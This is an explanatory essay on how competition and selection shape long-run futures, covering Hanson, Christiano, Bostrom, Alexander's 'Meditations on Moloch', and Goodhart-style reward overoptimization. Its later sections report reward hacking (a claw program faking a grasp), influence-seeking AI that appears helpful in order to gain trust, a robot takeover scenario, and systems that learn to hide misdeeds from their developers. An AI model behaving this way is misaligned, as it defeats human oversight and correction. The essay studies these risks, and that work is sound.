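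Whether a race through space would be this wasteful depends on how much is gained by using more energy. Accelerating a ship from 99 to 99.9 percent of the speed of light takes about three and a half times the energy and makes it less than 1 percent faster. Over a billion light-years, though, the faster ship arrives about 9 million years earlier, which is enough to win the territory if ownership goes to whoever lands first. Shulman accepted that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources for speed at first, but he expected them to cut back well before the end, because there would be fewer stars left to win by going faster as the universe filled up. Hanson worked out how colonists would behave, but didn't estimate the fraction of all resources they would burn.

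### Selection for patience

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, made a similar argument about competition in general. His median expectation was a future much more altruistic than the present, and he thought people were wrong to assume a slide toward ruthless competition and vanishing empathy. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another with copies of himself. Both have reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves. If the altruist started making people happy right away and ignored his rival's expansion, the rival would end up with the universe, so the altruist will compete first (or organize others to stop the expansion).

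Selection then has little basis for favoring some final aims over others, but it does favor people who care about the distant future. Patient investors earn higher returns and accumulate more wealth, and people who care about later generations may have more children to influence those generations. Citizens who care what government looks like in 100 years use their political influence to shape it, while others use theirs to win victories this year.

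Christiano offered two reasons why history doesn't look much like this. First, animals multiply and gather resources because of appetites they evolved, and rarely by planning backward from a distant goal. Similarly, organizations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others find it hard to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values.

Christiano's other reason was that values drift. Parents can't make children who share their values exactly. A foundation meant to last for generations has to hire staff, and its values slowly drift toward those of the people available to hire. Christiano expected machine intelligence to change this, because its designers might be able to set the next generation's values directly.

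A commenter objected that the agents humans can build in time, with stable values and long-range plans, might be too inefficient to survive competition with less scrupulous ones. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future seemed weak in the long run, unless it won an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else. But he agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, and that he hadn't addressed this. He put the chance that people would handle it at more than 50 percent but less than 90.

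He also shared Bostrom's worry about an economy of machines that experience nothing, and added that self-interest wouldn't lead such a population to change itself. So his optimism depends on altruists keeping some resources, though perhaps not many. He guessed that altruistic preferences would account for most of the world's value even if altruists controlled only 1 percent of its resources.

### What economists have proved

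Economists have a related theory about which traders survive in a market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, examined the old idea that markets favor people with accurate beliefs. They showed that in a complete market, where people can buy a claim that pays out if a given event happens, for every possible event, a trader's long-run survival depends entirely on the trader's beliefs and discount factor. The discount factor is the weight a trader gives to consumption one period from now compared with consumption today.

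Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, state the condition for a simple economy in which each period's outcome is an independent random draw. Each trader has a survival index,

log *β* − *D*

where *β* is the discount factor and *D* measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. If outcome *s* has true probability *p*ₛ and the trader thinks its probability is *q*ₛ, then *D* is the sum over all outcomes of *p*ₛ log(*p*ₛ/*q*ₛ), which is zero when the beliefs are correct. A trader whose index is lower than somebody else's vanishes, which means that the trader's consumption falls toward zero.

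Suppose two traders bet repeatedly on a fair coin. Carla has a discount factor of 0.96 but believes the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Dan has a discount factor of 0.95 and knows the coin is fair. Carla's index is about −0.041 − 0.020, or −0.061, and Dan's is −0.051, so Dan ends up with nearly everything. If Carla had also known the coin was fair, she would have won because she is more patient. If each trader consumed a fixed fraction of their wealth each round, as in Blume and Easley's main example, Dan's wealth would then have halved relative to hers about every 66 rounds.

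The index doesn't include how much each trader enjoys extra consumption, so long as going without entirely would be unbearable. This result is probably the closest thing to a proof that competition selects patience and accuracy and ignores other values. But the theorem covers only an economy with one good, which nobody produces and whose total supply is limited. The traders' tastes are just different appetites for that good, so the theorem doesn't directly compare someone who buys concerts with someone who buys rockets.

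A Locust gets what it wants by expanding, so it never has to choose between investing and enjoying itself. It behaves like a trader with a discount factor of 1. Anyone who even slightly prefers to enjoy things sooner falls behind it as long as growth continues. A Eudaimonian can keep up only if it is willing to postpone enjoyment for as long as the competition lasts.

Economic growth complicates the result further, and Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if total supply grows too quickly. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, found that survival also depends on relative risk aversion, which in models like his measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. The more quickly it does, the less reason a person has to save for a time when they will be richer anyway. Suppose the economy grows 3 percent a year, the interest rate is 4 percent, and two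 well-informed people both discount the future by 1 percent a year. Leaving risk aside, the standard growth rate for each person's consumption is the interest rate minus the discount rate, all divided by risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 1, consumption grows at 3 percent, as fast as the economy. With a risk aversion of 2, it grows at only 1.5 percent, and that person's share shrinks. So tastes can affect survival here, but through how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, not through what people want to consume.

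Blume and Easley also showed that their result can fail when markets are incomplete. For example, a woman who wrongly expects a disaster that no insurer covers might save more than her better-informed neighbor and end up richer. Uploads and AI systems would face many risks that nobody insures against, including new kinds of law and theft.

Theft and war are a more serious problem for the theory, because it depends on savers keeping what they save. In Hanson's race nobody owns the next star, and in Bostrom's scenarios the powerful might take what eudaemonic agents have. An agent with a 2 percent chance each year of losing everything has reason to discount the future by roughly another 2 percent a year, and may do better buying weapons than investing.

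Imperfect copying has a similar effect. Suppose 1 percent of an agent's successors lose its values in each generation. A resource left to them is then worth about 1 percent less to the agent for each generation that passes before it is used, so a discount factor of 0.99 per generation falls to about 0.98. The agent has less reason to save, and some of what it does save goes to successors who want something else. An intent-aligned AI trustee could help by keeping the aims it was given. But it would save only as much as its principal wanted, so an impatient principal would still lose ground to more patient competitors.

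### How fast a spender loses ground

Even if a spender's share must shrink, it might shrink too slowly to worry about. In a 2021 exchange about whether intent alignment would be enough, Christiano wrote that if the average savings rate is 99 percent and his own is 95 percent, his share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

The answer depends on what the percentages refer to. Suppose first that they are shares of income, and that wealth grows in proportion to the income saved. If *F* is the factor by which the economy grows, *s* is one person's savings rate and *S* the average, that person's share is multiplied by

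*F*^((*s* − *S*)/*S*) = 10,000^(−0.04/0.99) ≈ 0.69

The share falls to 69 percent of its starting level, whatever the rate of return.

Suppose instead that people keep 95 or 99 percent of their wealth each period and consume the rest, and that a return *R* multiplies what they keep. If the economy as a whole keeps a fraction *S*, it grows by a factor of *S* × *R* each period and takes *n* = ln *F* / ln(*S* × *R*) periods to grow by a factor of *F* = 10,000. Over those periods, the share of a person who keeps a fraction *s* is multiplied by (*s*/*S*)^*n*.

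| What the saver keeps | Return | Periods needed | Share left, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of income | Any | Depends on the return | 69% |
| 95% of wealth each period | Wealth would double | 13.5 | 57% |
| 95% of wealth each period | Wealth would grow 5% | 238 | Under 0.01% |

Christiano's "about half" is exactly right on this second reading if wealth would grow by about 75 percent per period. With a return of 5 percent, the saver's wealth is multiplied by 0.95 × 1.05, or 0.9975, each period, so it shrinks to 55 percent of what it was while everyone else's grows. Someone who spends 5 percent of their wealth while earning 5 percent is living on their whole income, whereas the average person in this case saves about four-fifths of theirs.

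So a small gap in saving does little harm when returns are high, as they might be in an AI-driven boom, but a great deal when returns are low. The gap might also be large, since Christiano put the current global savings rate at only 25 percent. If that rate is measured as a share of income, a person who kept saving a quarter of their income while everyone else saved all of it would end up ten times richer than before, but with a thousandth of their original share of wealth.

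Spending may not have to grow with wealth, however. Suppose a community owns $100 billion, earns 10 percent a year on it, and spends a fixed $1 billion a year on its members' lives, while its rivals earn the same return and spend nothing. Its share of the world's wealth falls by a tenth in total and then levels off, because $1 billion becomes a negligible part of its income. Christiano relied on something like this when he argued that a society could give everyone alive a rapidly rising quality of life for a small fraction of its initial wealth. The argument works for a population whose numbers and needs grow much more slowly than the economy, but not for Hanson's uploads, who multiply until wages approach the cost of keeping them running.

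Christiano also pointed out that taxes typically move far more from high savers to low savers than a spender loses in this way. Low-tax countries might gradually win out, but he expected that to happen even more slowly, and far more slowly than wars take people's property.

### Values that cannot wait

Some of what people value can't be postponed. An old man in one of the cheap care homes who has nobody to talk to this year will have died by the time his family's savings have grown 10,000-fold. Friendships between particular people can't be postponed either, nor can a childhood. A society could forgo these things and later pay for other people's friendships and childhoods, but its members would have to care about those about as much as their own.

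Christiano accepted this. He expected preferences about one's own fate to die out eventually, leaving preferences about society in the very long run, which he thought were mostly altruistic. He guessed that if people with these preferences bargained over the future, the result would be perhaps 10 times worse than a future that followed his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He acknowledged that his evidence came mostly from academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical even of people who think about the distant future.

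A later critique, *Should we expect the future to be good?*, disputes even the claim that competition favors patience. People who care about the distant future have more reason to fear irreversible mistakes, so they may hold back from drastic action, while a politician with a short horizon may reshape institutions for decades just to win the next election.

The critique also argues that patient people needn't be benevolent. Religious and political fanatics often have a vision of the distant future and work hard to bring it about. In one of the paper's simulations, 1 percent of the initial population has benevolent long-term values, 0.2 percent are fanatics, and the rest care mainly about the short term. The benevolent group spreads at a rate of 1.5 and the fanatics at 1.8, compared with 1 for the rest. The benevolent group grows to just over 20 percent, then declines as the fanatics take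 over. The paper concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead indefinitely, but considers it just as implausible that the benevolent would always spread faster than every group of fanatics.

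## 2014 to 2016: "Meditations on Moloch" and economies without people

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander argued that the kind of competition Hanson and Bostrom feared among uploads and across star systems was already eroding what people value in fish farming, house buying and scientific publishing. Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, took his title from an ancient god of child sacrifice. In Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", Moloch is the reason a world that could be fair has prisons and smokestacks instead. Alexander similarly asked who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it.

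Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" describes an imaginary country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen might hate the rules, but each obeys for fear of the others.

Alexander admitted that this was contrived, and followed it with fourteen examples that were more familiar, including arms races, cancer, and parents who both take jobs to outbid other parents for houses near good schools. They share a pattern in which people competing for one thing get an opportunity to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the opportunity prosper, and the rest have to copy them or drop out. Everyone ends up in about the same position relative to their rivals as before, but without what they gave up, and the process repeats when another opportunity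 appears.

### Fish farms and rats

That description fits some of Alexander's examples much better than others. It fits his fish farmers, who share a lake. Each of 1,000 farms earns $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs its owner $300 a month. One owner's monthly profit then depends on what the others do:

| | The other 999 farms use filters | The other 999 farms don't |
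|---|---|---|
| **This owner uses a filter** | $700 | −$299 |
| **This owner doesn't** | $999 | $0 |

In either case, an owner gains $299 by switching off the filter, so all 1,000 owners do so and earn nothing, when they could have earned $700 each. In this negative-sum competition, every owner would do better under a rule that bound them all, and so has a reason to vote for one. The owners' values haven't changed, and they would run the filters again within a month if inspectors arrived.

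Alexander's rats are in a different position. They land on an island full of food, where they compose great works of art and breed until the island can feed no more than 10,000. Then one sect gives up art to spend more time scrounging, and fewer of its members starve. Suppose the scroungers begin as 1 percent of the population and leave 5 percent more surviving young per generation than the artists do:

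| Generation | Artists | Scroungers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 50 | 8,962 | 1,038 |
| 100 | 4,295 | 5,705 |
| 200 | 57 | 9,943 |

On the island, the two groups' relative positions change completely. Whether the scroungers would have signed a treaty that set aside time for art depends on what they want. No scrounger in generation 200 eats better than its ancestors did, because the island is as crowded as ever. If the scroungers miss music, they have a reason to sign, and the island is another case like the fish farm. But if all they want is a great many descendants, signing would mean giving up almost everything they stand to gain.

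An enforceable agreement is enough to save the lake. The artists can save the art from scroungers who don't want it only by buying them off or overpowering them, which gets harder with every generation. Alexander wrote that coordination only works when the people coordinating have at least 51 percent of the force. If force is proportional to numbers, the artists lose their majority after about 94 generations. Shulman's advice to postpone what you value won't help them much, because the competition they would have to wait out never ends on a full island.

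Popular accounts of Moloch tend to repeat the essay's lake example, which is about coordination, and omit its rat example, which is about selection. The podcast Clearer Thinking, for example, explained Moloch as a many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by being selfish though all would do better by cooperating. In a long reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, the blogger Nintil complained that the essay mixed different problems. Alexander had written that he knew of nobody who supported corporate subsidies on principle, and Nintil replied that corporations and their employees want them. Nintil also argued that a sweatshop owner may pay badly because he doesn't care about his workers, not because his rivals force him to.

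### What has held the process back

Alexander offered four explanations for why we still have art, weekends and love if competition strips away everything it can. He thought technology would undermine all four.

One is that resources are unusually plentiful. He compared our age to the time after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when the first animals to find it have plenty to eat until faster breeders multiply and use up the surplus. Agents that can copy themselves would use up a surplus very quickly.

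Another restraint is that bodies have limits. An owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, and a woman can have only one baby every nine months. Alexander discussed the Quiverfull movement, Christians who aim for very large families. Its supporters calculated that if they began as 2 percent of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be half the population within three generations. But they admitted in the same article that 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, each Quiverfull couple would raise only 1.6 successors and the movement would shrink. Software that copies itself exactly would not lose successors this way.

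Firms and politicians also succeed partly by giving people what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to please American drinkers and attract Ethiopian workers. If it finds a pesticide that raises yields but secretly makes customers sick, profit gives it a reason to use the pesticide against its customers' interests. If a robot learns to pick coffee more cheaply, the plantation no longer has to attract workers. The essay's argument here is close to proxy-optimizing misalignment, since profit stands in for what people want, but in this case competition stops a decent owner from ignoring the proxy.

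The last restraint is coordination, through governments, guilds, friendships and religions. Alexander feared that untraceable markets and better propaganda would weaken coordination, and that a superintelligence would hold more than half of the power.

He saw two likely endings: a single machine pursuing some arbitrary goal, or Hanson's uploads editing themselves until nothing human was left. His remedy was a "Gardener", a superintelligence with human values that could permanently suppress all competition. This requires intent alignment, or something close to it, and one machine winning outright. *The Polarity Problem* suggests that humanity would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one, because humans would be less likely to lose power.

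### Poor humans and happy slaves

Alexander had been reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that month. The book's chapter on multipolar worlds repeats much of the 2004 paper, including the outsourcing of minds, but it says more about the remaining biological humans. Most of them might be idle and very poor, living on savings or state support. Anti-aging medicine and virtual reality would exist, but these people might be unable to afford either.

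*Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the chapter, doubts that this is especially likely. Much like Hanson in 1994, it argues that people who own some capital should do well, provided nobody takes most of it and their population doesn't grow too much. That is a fair reply about poverty, but it assumes that property is secure, which Bostrom had questioned in 2004.

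The chapter also considers the machines' own welfare, which might matter more than that of the relatively few humans. Digital workers might live much like slaves whatever their legal status, and employers might select minds that liked living that way. Hanson objected in the group's discussion that a low wage is not slavery, since most people in history were poor without living like slaves. Another participant doubted that the ems' pleasant surroundings would last, because ems who cared about them would lose out to ems who thought only about their jobs. That follows only if the surroundings distract the ems from work, since simulating a sea view for an office would take very little computing power.

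One participant proposed a way to keep copying from bankrupting a welfare state. The state could give one vote and one basic income to each lineage, however many copies it contained. Someone who made 30,000 copies of himself would divide a single income among them, so his copying would not reduce anyone else's income. Others pointed out that efficient lineages might still take resources from the rest by force, hacking or politics, and that a power able to stop them all would be a singleton.

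The book also contains the best-known description of Bostrom's uninhabited society, "a Disneyland with no children". In Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), Alexander argued that any agent that sacrificed earnings for a principle would eventually go extinct. He saw one faint hope, which he labeled crackpottery, that patterns in the economic activity might begin to copy themselves and that some might evolve into new minds.

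### A battery company with no customers

In 2016, Alexander described an economy that had lost its people without anyone uploading their mind. He raised the idea in his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em* and developed it in *Ascended Economy?* on the same blog.

A company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers are supporting families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer. Then the company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, and profits rise each time. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Once every company is like this, the economy can build mines, railways and even spacecraft without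 benefiting anyone.

Alexander was mostly reassuring about whose wishes these companies would serve. The first companies had to sell to humans, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every chain of orders should lead back to a person. Humans also put up the original money, so they should remain the ultimate owners. A reader made a similar objection in the comments, arguing that software can replace managers and investors, but a few million extremely rich humans would still own the machines even if nearly everyone became economically obsolete.

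Alexander thought the chain could break by accident. A steel company might accept payment in mining robots while a robot company accepted payment in steel, and both could keep expanding even if no one wanted either product. Or a hundred layers of companies might separate a mine from the nearest human, with each layer slightly misjudging what the next one needed. If every layer preserved 99 percent of the purpose passed to it and the errors never canceled out, 37 percent would reach the mine, compared with less than 1 percent if every layer preserved 95 percent.

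Even with the chain intact, a company told to maximize shareholder value might do things its shareholders would hate. Alexander suggested that it might destroy South America, along with its own shareholders, for a profit if it was instructed to maximize the value of the shares but not to protect the shareholders' lives. He concluded that automation would turn the political problem of regulating companies into the technical problem of giving machines the right goals.

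As he tells it, the ascended economy largely results from proxy-optimizing misalignment. Intent-aligned managers would shut down the steel loop when their owners saw no use for it, and they wouldn't kill the owners to raise the share price. But they would still follow their owners' instructions on dividends, so a growing share of the economy would serve the owners who reinvested most.

Some owners might not be people. Alexander imagined a philanthropist endowing an automated charity for mathematical research, and reasoned that if such entities held 0.1 percent of the money, they would have only 0.1 percent of the influence. Their influence would stay that small only if their share did. A fund instructed only to grow would not spend money on retirement or children's education, so its share could keep rising even if its managers followed its founder's instructions perfectly.

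Alexander didn't expect any of this to happen, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* nevertheless credits the idea as a forerunner of its own "production web" of automated companies.

### Are people really this trapped?

Nintil argued that Alexander had assumed perfectly selfish people, and that making them even 95 percent selfish would change the outcome. In the country of electric shocks, someone would complain to his family at dinner, they would refuse to kill him, and word would spread to other households until the rule collapsed. Most real dilemmas also recur among people who know one another, which gives them a reason to cooperate. The podcast Very Bad Wizards similarly asked whether Alexander had ignored Joseph Henrich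 and Robert Frank, who have written about how culture and emotion help people cooperate.

These are good objections to the bleaker examples. Alexander had counted friendship and social norms among the things that keep people out of traps, so the dispute is partly over how strong they are, and he probably underrated them. But they work less well among a thousand strangers than at a dinner table, and nobody has shown that automated companies would have anything similar. (Beren Millidge later argued that competition itself produces cooperation.)

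Nintil also denied that markets are as ruthless as the essay supposes. Perfect competition, in which a firm that spends a cent more than it must goes bankrupt, hardly exists. The companies behind PayPal were exhausting themselves fighting each other in early 2000, so they merged. Countries haven't generally raced to the bottom either. Research Nintil cites found no such race in pollution control, though there was some evidence of one in labor rules. Competition therefore often leaves room for other values, but we can't infer from these cases how much room there would be among firms that can copy their best manager overnight.

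Nintil proposed private property as a solution for the rats. If each group owned a plot and limited its own numbers, the artists could keep living well on a crowded island as long as the other rats stayed off their land. Unlike an appeal to shared interests, this could work even if the scroungers cared nothing for art. But someone would have to defend the land against hungry scroungers.

The two writers also disagreed about slavery in the American South. Alexander believed it was probably inefficient, and used it to argue that cruelty eventually becomes unprofitable. Nintil, following the economic historian Robert Fogel, replied that slavery was efficient, but that people can decide it is wrong and end it anyway. If Fogel was right, physical limits protected the slaves less than Alexander supposed, and moral conviction mattered more. But freeing them also took a war, which was won by the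 side with more men and factories.

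## 2017 to 2019: AI systems that optimize the wrong target

By 2017, laboratories were building AI systems with deep learning, in which developers take a large neural network, let it attempt a task, score the results, and adjust the network so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. The developers choose the score, but nobody writes down the goals the finished system should have, and nobody can easily read its actual goals off the network afterward. These systems differ in this respect from Hanson's uploads, which have the values of the people whose brains were scanned, and from Alexander's battery company, which is instructed to maximize profit.

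Hanson had thought uploads might come first because an intelligent program looked so hard to write. Deep learning avoided that difficulty, much as scanning a brain would, because training a network takes little understanding of how thinking works. It also produced working systems while uploading remained an idea. For people who worried about the long-run future, what these trained systems would end up pursuing became a more immediate question than how uploads would compete.

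*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes several odd results from early experiments. In one, people rewarded a program for grasping a ball with a claw, judging its success through a camera. The program learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

A program can learn the wrong goal even when it is scored on the right one. In another experiment, a program earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which took one key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers then made keys more plentiful than boxes, the program kept collecting keys it didn't need, and a more capable version would only have done so faster.

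### What Christiano meant by alignment

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) addressed how to create agents that behave as their users intend. Christiano's definition of alignment from the same year is narrower, because it requires only that a system try to do what its principal wants. He had earlier called his subject "AI control", following Bostrom, and changed the name after an email discussion in 2017. Control would include locking a hostile AI in a secure box, whereas an aligned AI has no hostile aims to contain. By 2019 he was using the term "intent alignment", which distinguished his meaning from broader uses of "alignment".

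The definition leaves out competence, whether the principal's wishes are decent, and what happens when many aligned systems compete on behalf of different principals. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano acknowledged that AI could go badly in ways other than misalignment.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often debated these questions with Christiano, thought the omissions from Christiano's narrow definition of alignment were too convenient. An assistant that sincerely tries to help might still give people power faster than their moral judgment can adapt, or persuade them with a wrong argument. Dai considered such problems urgent and feared that a narrow definition would make them look secondary. Christiano conceded that he shouldn't have used a definition to suggest which research mattered most, but he still wanted to discuss the problems separately. Separating them seems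 right for the question here, because defining alignment more broadly would make "alignment prevents bad futures" true by definition.

### How a proxy fails under pressure

The AI manager of the care home in the first town goes wrong because it searches hard for a high satisfaction score. Basic probability theory shows when such a search fails.

Suppose the manager considers many plans for running the home. Let *V* be how good a plan really is for the residents and *X* the error in the survey, so the plan's score is *U* = *V* + *X*. Assume *V* and *X* are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because value and error have the same distribution, each contributes half the score on average. If the manager picks a plan that scores 4, its expected value is therefore 2.

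Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normal distributions. With both means at zero, it is

E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*))

If the survey's errors have a standard deviation of 3, their variance is 9 and the fraction falls to a tenth. A plan that scores 10 should then be expected to be only one standard deviation better than average. Expected quality still always rises with the score, so searching harder wastes the manager's effort but does no damage.

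That reassuring result depends on extreme errors being extremely rare. Suppose instead that one plan in 100 happens to exploit a flaw in the survey, and that errors for such plans have a standard deviation of 10, while the other 99 are as before.

| Score of the chosen plan | Expected true value, ordinary errors only | Expected true value, one plan in 100 exploits a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
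| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

At a score of 4, about 93 percent of plans are still ordinary, but at a score of 6, about 91 percent exploit the flaw. An owner who accepted a plan with a score of 4 would do far better than one who insisted on an 8.

This mixture only imitates what statisticians call a heavy tail, in which extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens with the real thing. If errors are independent of value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises without limit, the expected true value of the selected option sinks back to the average of all options. The whole search achieves no more than a random pick. If the tail of the errors falls off faster than any exponential, and value has no upper limit, harder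 selection keeps raising the true value indefinitely. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* informally explains the difference between normal and heavy-tailed errors. Under a normal distribution, fewer than one in 100 of the cases at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. Each further step is so improbable that a very high score most likely comes from a combination of value and error. With heavy-tailed errors, the entire score most likely comes from one extreme error.

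El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and finds that the way the error depends on the goal also matters. In the care home, for example, the manager raises the score with staff hours taken from the bedridden man, so the plans with the largest errors are also bad plans. Selecting for a high score can't do worse on average than picking at random when the goal and the error are independent, but here it can, because they are not.

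Chatbot developers face this problem directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. To test how far such training could go without the expense of human judgments, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimized answers against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the large model's scores for those answers rose and then fell.

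When the researchers generated *n* answers and kept the one that the small model liked best, the curve fitted

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *R* is the true gain, *α* and *β* are constants, and *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's usual output. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues based the formula on experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. If the errors had been independent and normally distributed, the true score would never have fallen, so at least one of those assumptions must have failed. Heavy tails may not be the reason, because Kwa and colleagues examined two other reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. They thought the independence assumption was more likely to fail in practice.

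Collecting more human judgments helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the logarithm of the number of comparisons and the amount of optimization. By that rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 41 percent.

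### You get what you measure

*What failure looks like* extends the problem from one system to a whole society. In Christiano's example, anyone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Helping Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder to do this way, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it widens the existing gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and how well they can pursue goals that aren't.

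In the first part of the post, people hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue such measures. Police forces reduce complaints and make citizens feel safer, first by preventing crime and later by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that the money has had some effect on the world. For a while, people notice these problems and fix them with better measures or bans. Then the fixes become too complicated for people to work out by reasoning and require trial and error, which is again guided by something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they really are getting richer for a time.

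One reader expected people to avoid this by using AI to improve their own reasoning. That would work if the AI were optimized to improve it, but a system trained on whether users feel better informed would also be optimizing the wrong target. Another reader asked whether the post simply described current events. To some extent it does, since Christiano thought AI would strengthen tendencies that institutions already have.

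He said less about why nobody could reverse the process later. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives several reasons. A police chief who realizes a crime-prediction program is unfair may keep it anyway, because dropping it would raise reported crime and damage the chief's career. Executives who profit from a bad measure can lobby against reform. People may be unsure that anything is wrong, or may be unable to do without the systems, and the systems may resist correction. The British colonization of New Zealand followed a similar course. Each Māori chief needed guns once other chiefs had them, and trade with the British brought benefits before it led to confiscation and war.

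So competition can entrench a bad target without having created it. Christiano also expected any state that slowed down to fall behind economically and militarily, like Bostrom's country that subsidizes worthwhile lives. But Bostrom's country is paying for something its rivals no longer want, whereas everyone in Christiano's story might gladly switch to AI that did what they meant, if anyone knew how to build it.

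### Systems that seek influence

The second part of the post concerns systems that no longer pursue even the measurable stand-in. Christiano describes training as a search among policies, meaning ways of behaving, that keeps those with high scores. If the search finds a policy that understands the world well and seeks influence for its own ends, that policy will score well, because AI systems with high scores get deployed and trusted. Developers can't use the score alone to distinguish it from a policy that is trying to help.

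Christiano didn't know how often training would find such policies. He worried because many goals give a system reason to seek influence, while the goal its developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes a network gradually, and the network might acquire roughly the right aims before it is sophisticated enough to scheme. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

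Testing might make matters worse. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Such systems would do useful work for years. Eventually a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might cause several of them to fail together, when people could no longer recover without them. The rest would then gain more by competing for control of what came next than by continuing to cooperate.

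Carl Shulman complained in the comments that the mild wording hid how this would end. He argued that any effective army would be robotic by that stage, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have military force that even a united humanity couldn't overcome. The word "influence" had led at least one journalist to think of social persuasion. Christiano agreed that the post understated the outcome, and said he had meant influence to include control of the military. He expected a robot takeover perhaps a year or so after things went badly wrong.

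He had played down the robots because he thought the chance to prevent disaster would come earlier, while people could still correct the systems. He also thought stories about killer robots make the problem look too easy. Developers could probably train systems not to kill people, for example by rewarding plans whose predicted results look acceptable on video. They could still lose control of a world too complicated for the videos to show what was wrong. Shulman doubted that people would remain alive but not in control for long. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to fix the remaining problems, and to lose nearly everything if they couldn't.

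Wei Dai objected more broadly that a vivid story might lead readers to forget other dangers. For example, people might use loyal AIs to build separate utopias, some of them terrible, or might lock in their values too early to protect them from manipulation. Christiano answered that these problems were different from intent alignment, and that he was only describing what would follow if people failed to solve intent alignment. His median expectation was that they would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. *What failure looks like* therefore doesn't show that a world in which every AI system does as its principal wishes would be safe.

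### Selection in training and selection in the world

Influence-seeking policies spread through selection, like Hanson's hardworking lawyers and Bostrom's mindless outsourcers. The process has the same elements as the spread of cheap care homes in the second town, but those elements occur in different places.

| | Uploads, firms and care homes | Influence-seeking policies |
|---|---|---|
| **What varies** | Owners, firms or lineages in the world | Possible behaviors of a network in training |
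| **What succeeds** | Whatever earns, grows or survives | Whatever gets a high score from the developers |
| **How success carries over** | Copying, reinvestment or imitation | Each update starts from the previous version |
| **Whether the winners must deceive** | No, since they can be open about their aims | Usually, if developers would reject their aims |
| **Whether intent alignment prevents the loss** | No | Yes |

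Developers can change the test or stop the training, which nobody in a market can do. But they can only select for what they can observe. Christiano's later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), compared training on results to breeding an organism for fitness without looking at how it makes decisions. An AI system that receives a low reward for wrecking a server may learn not to wreck servers, or it may learn to make sure that nobody finds out. Both lessons would avoid the penalty, and Christiano thought it very unclear which one the system would learn.

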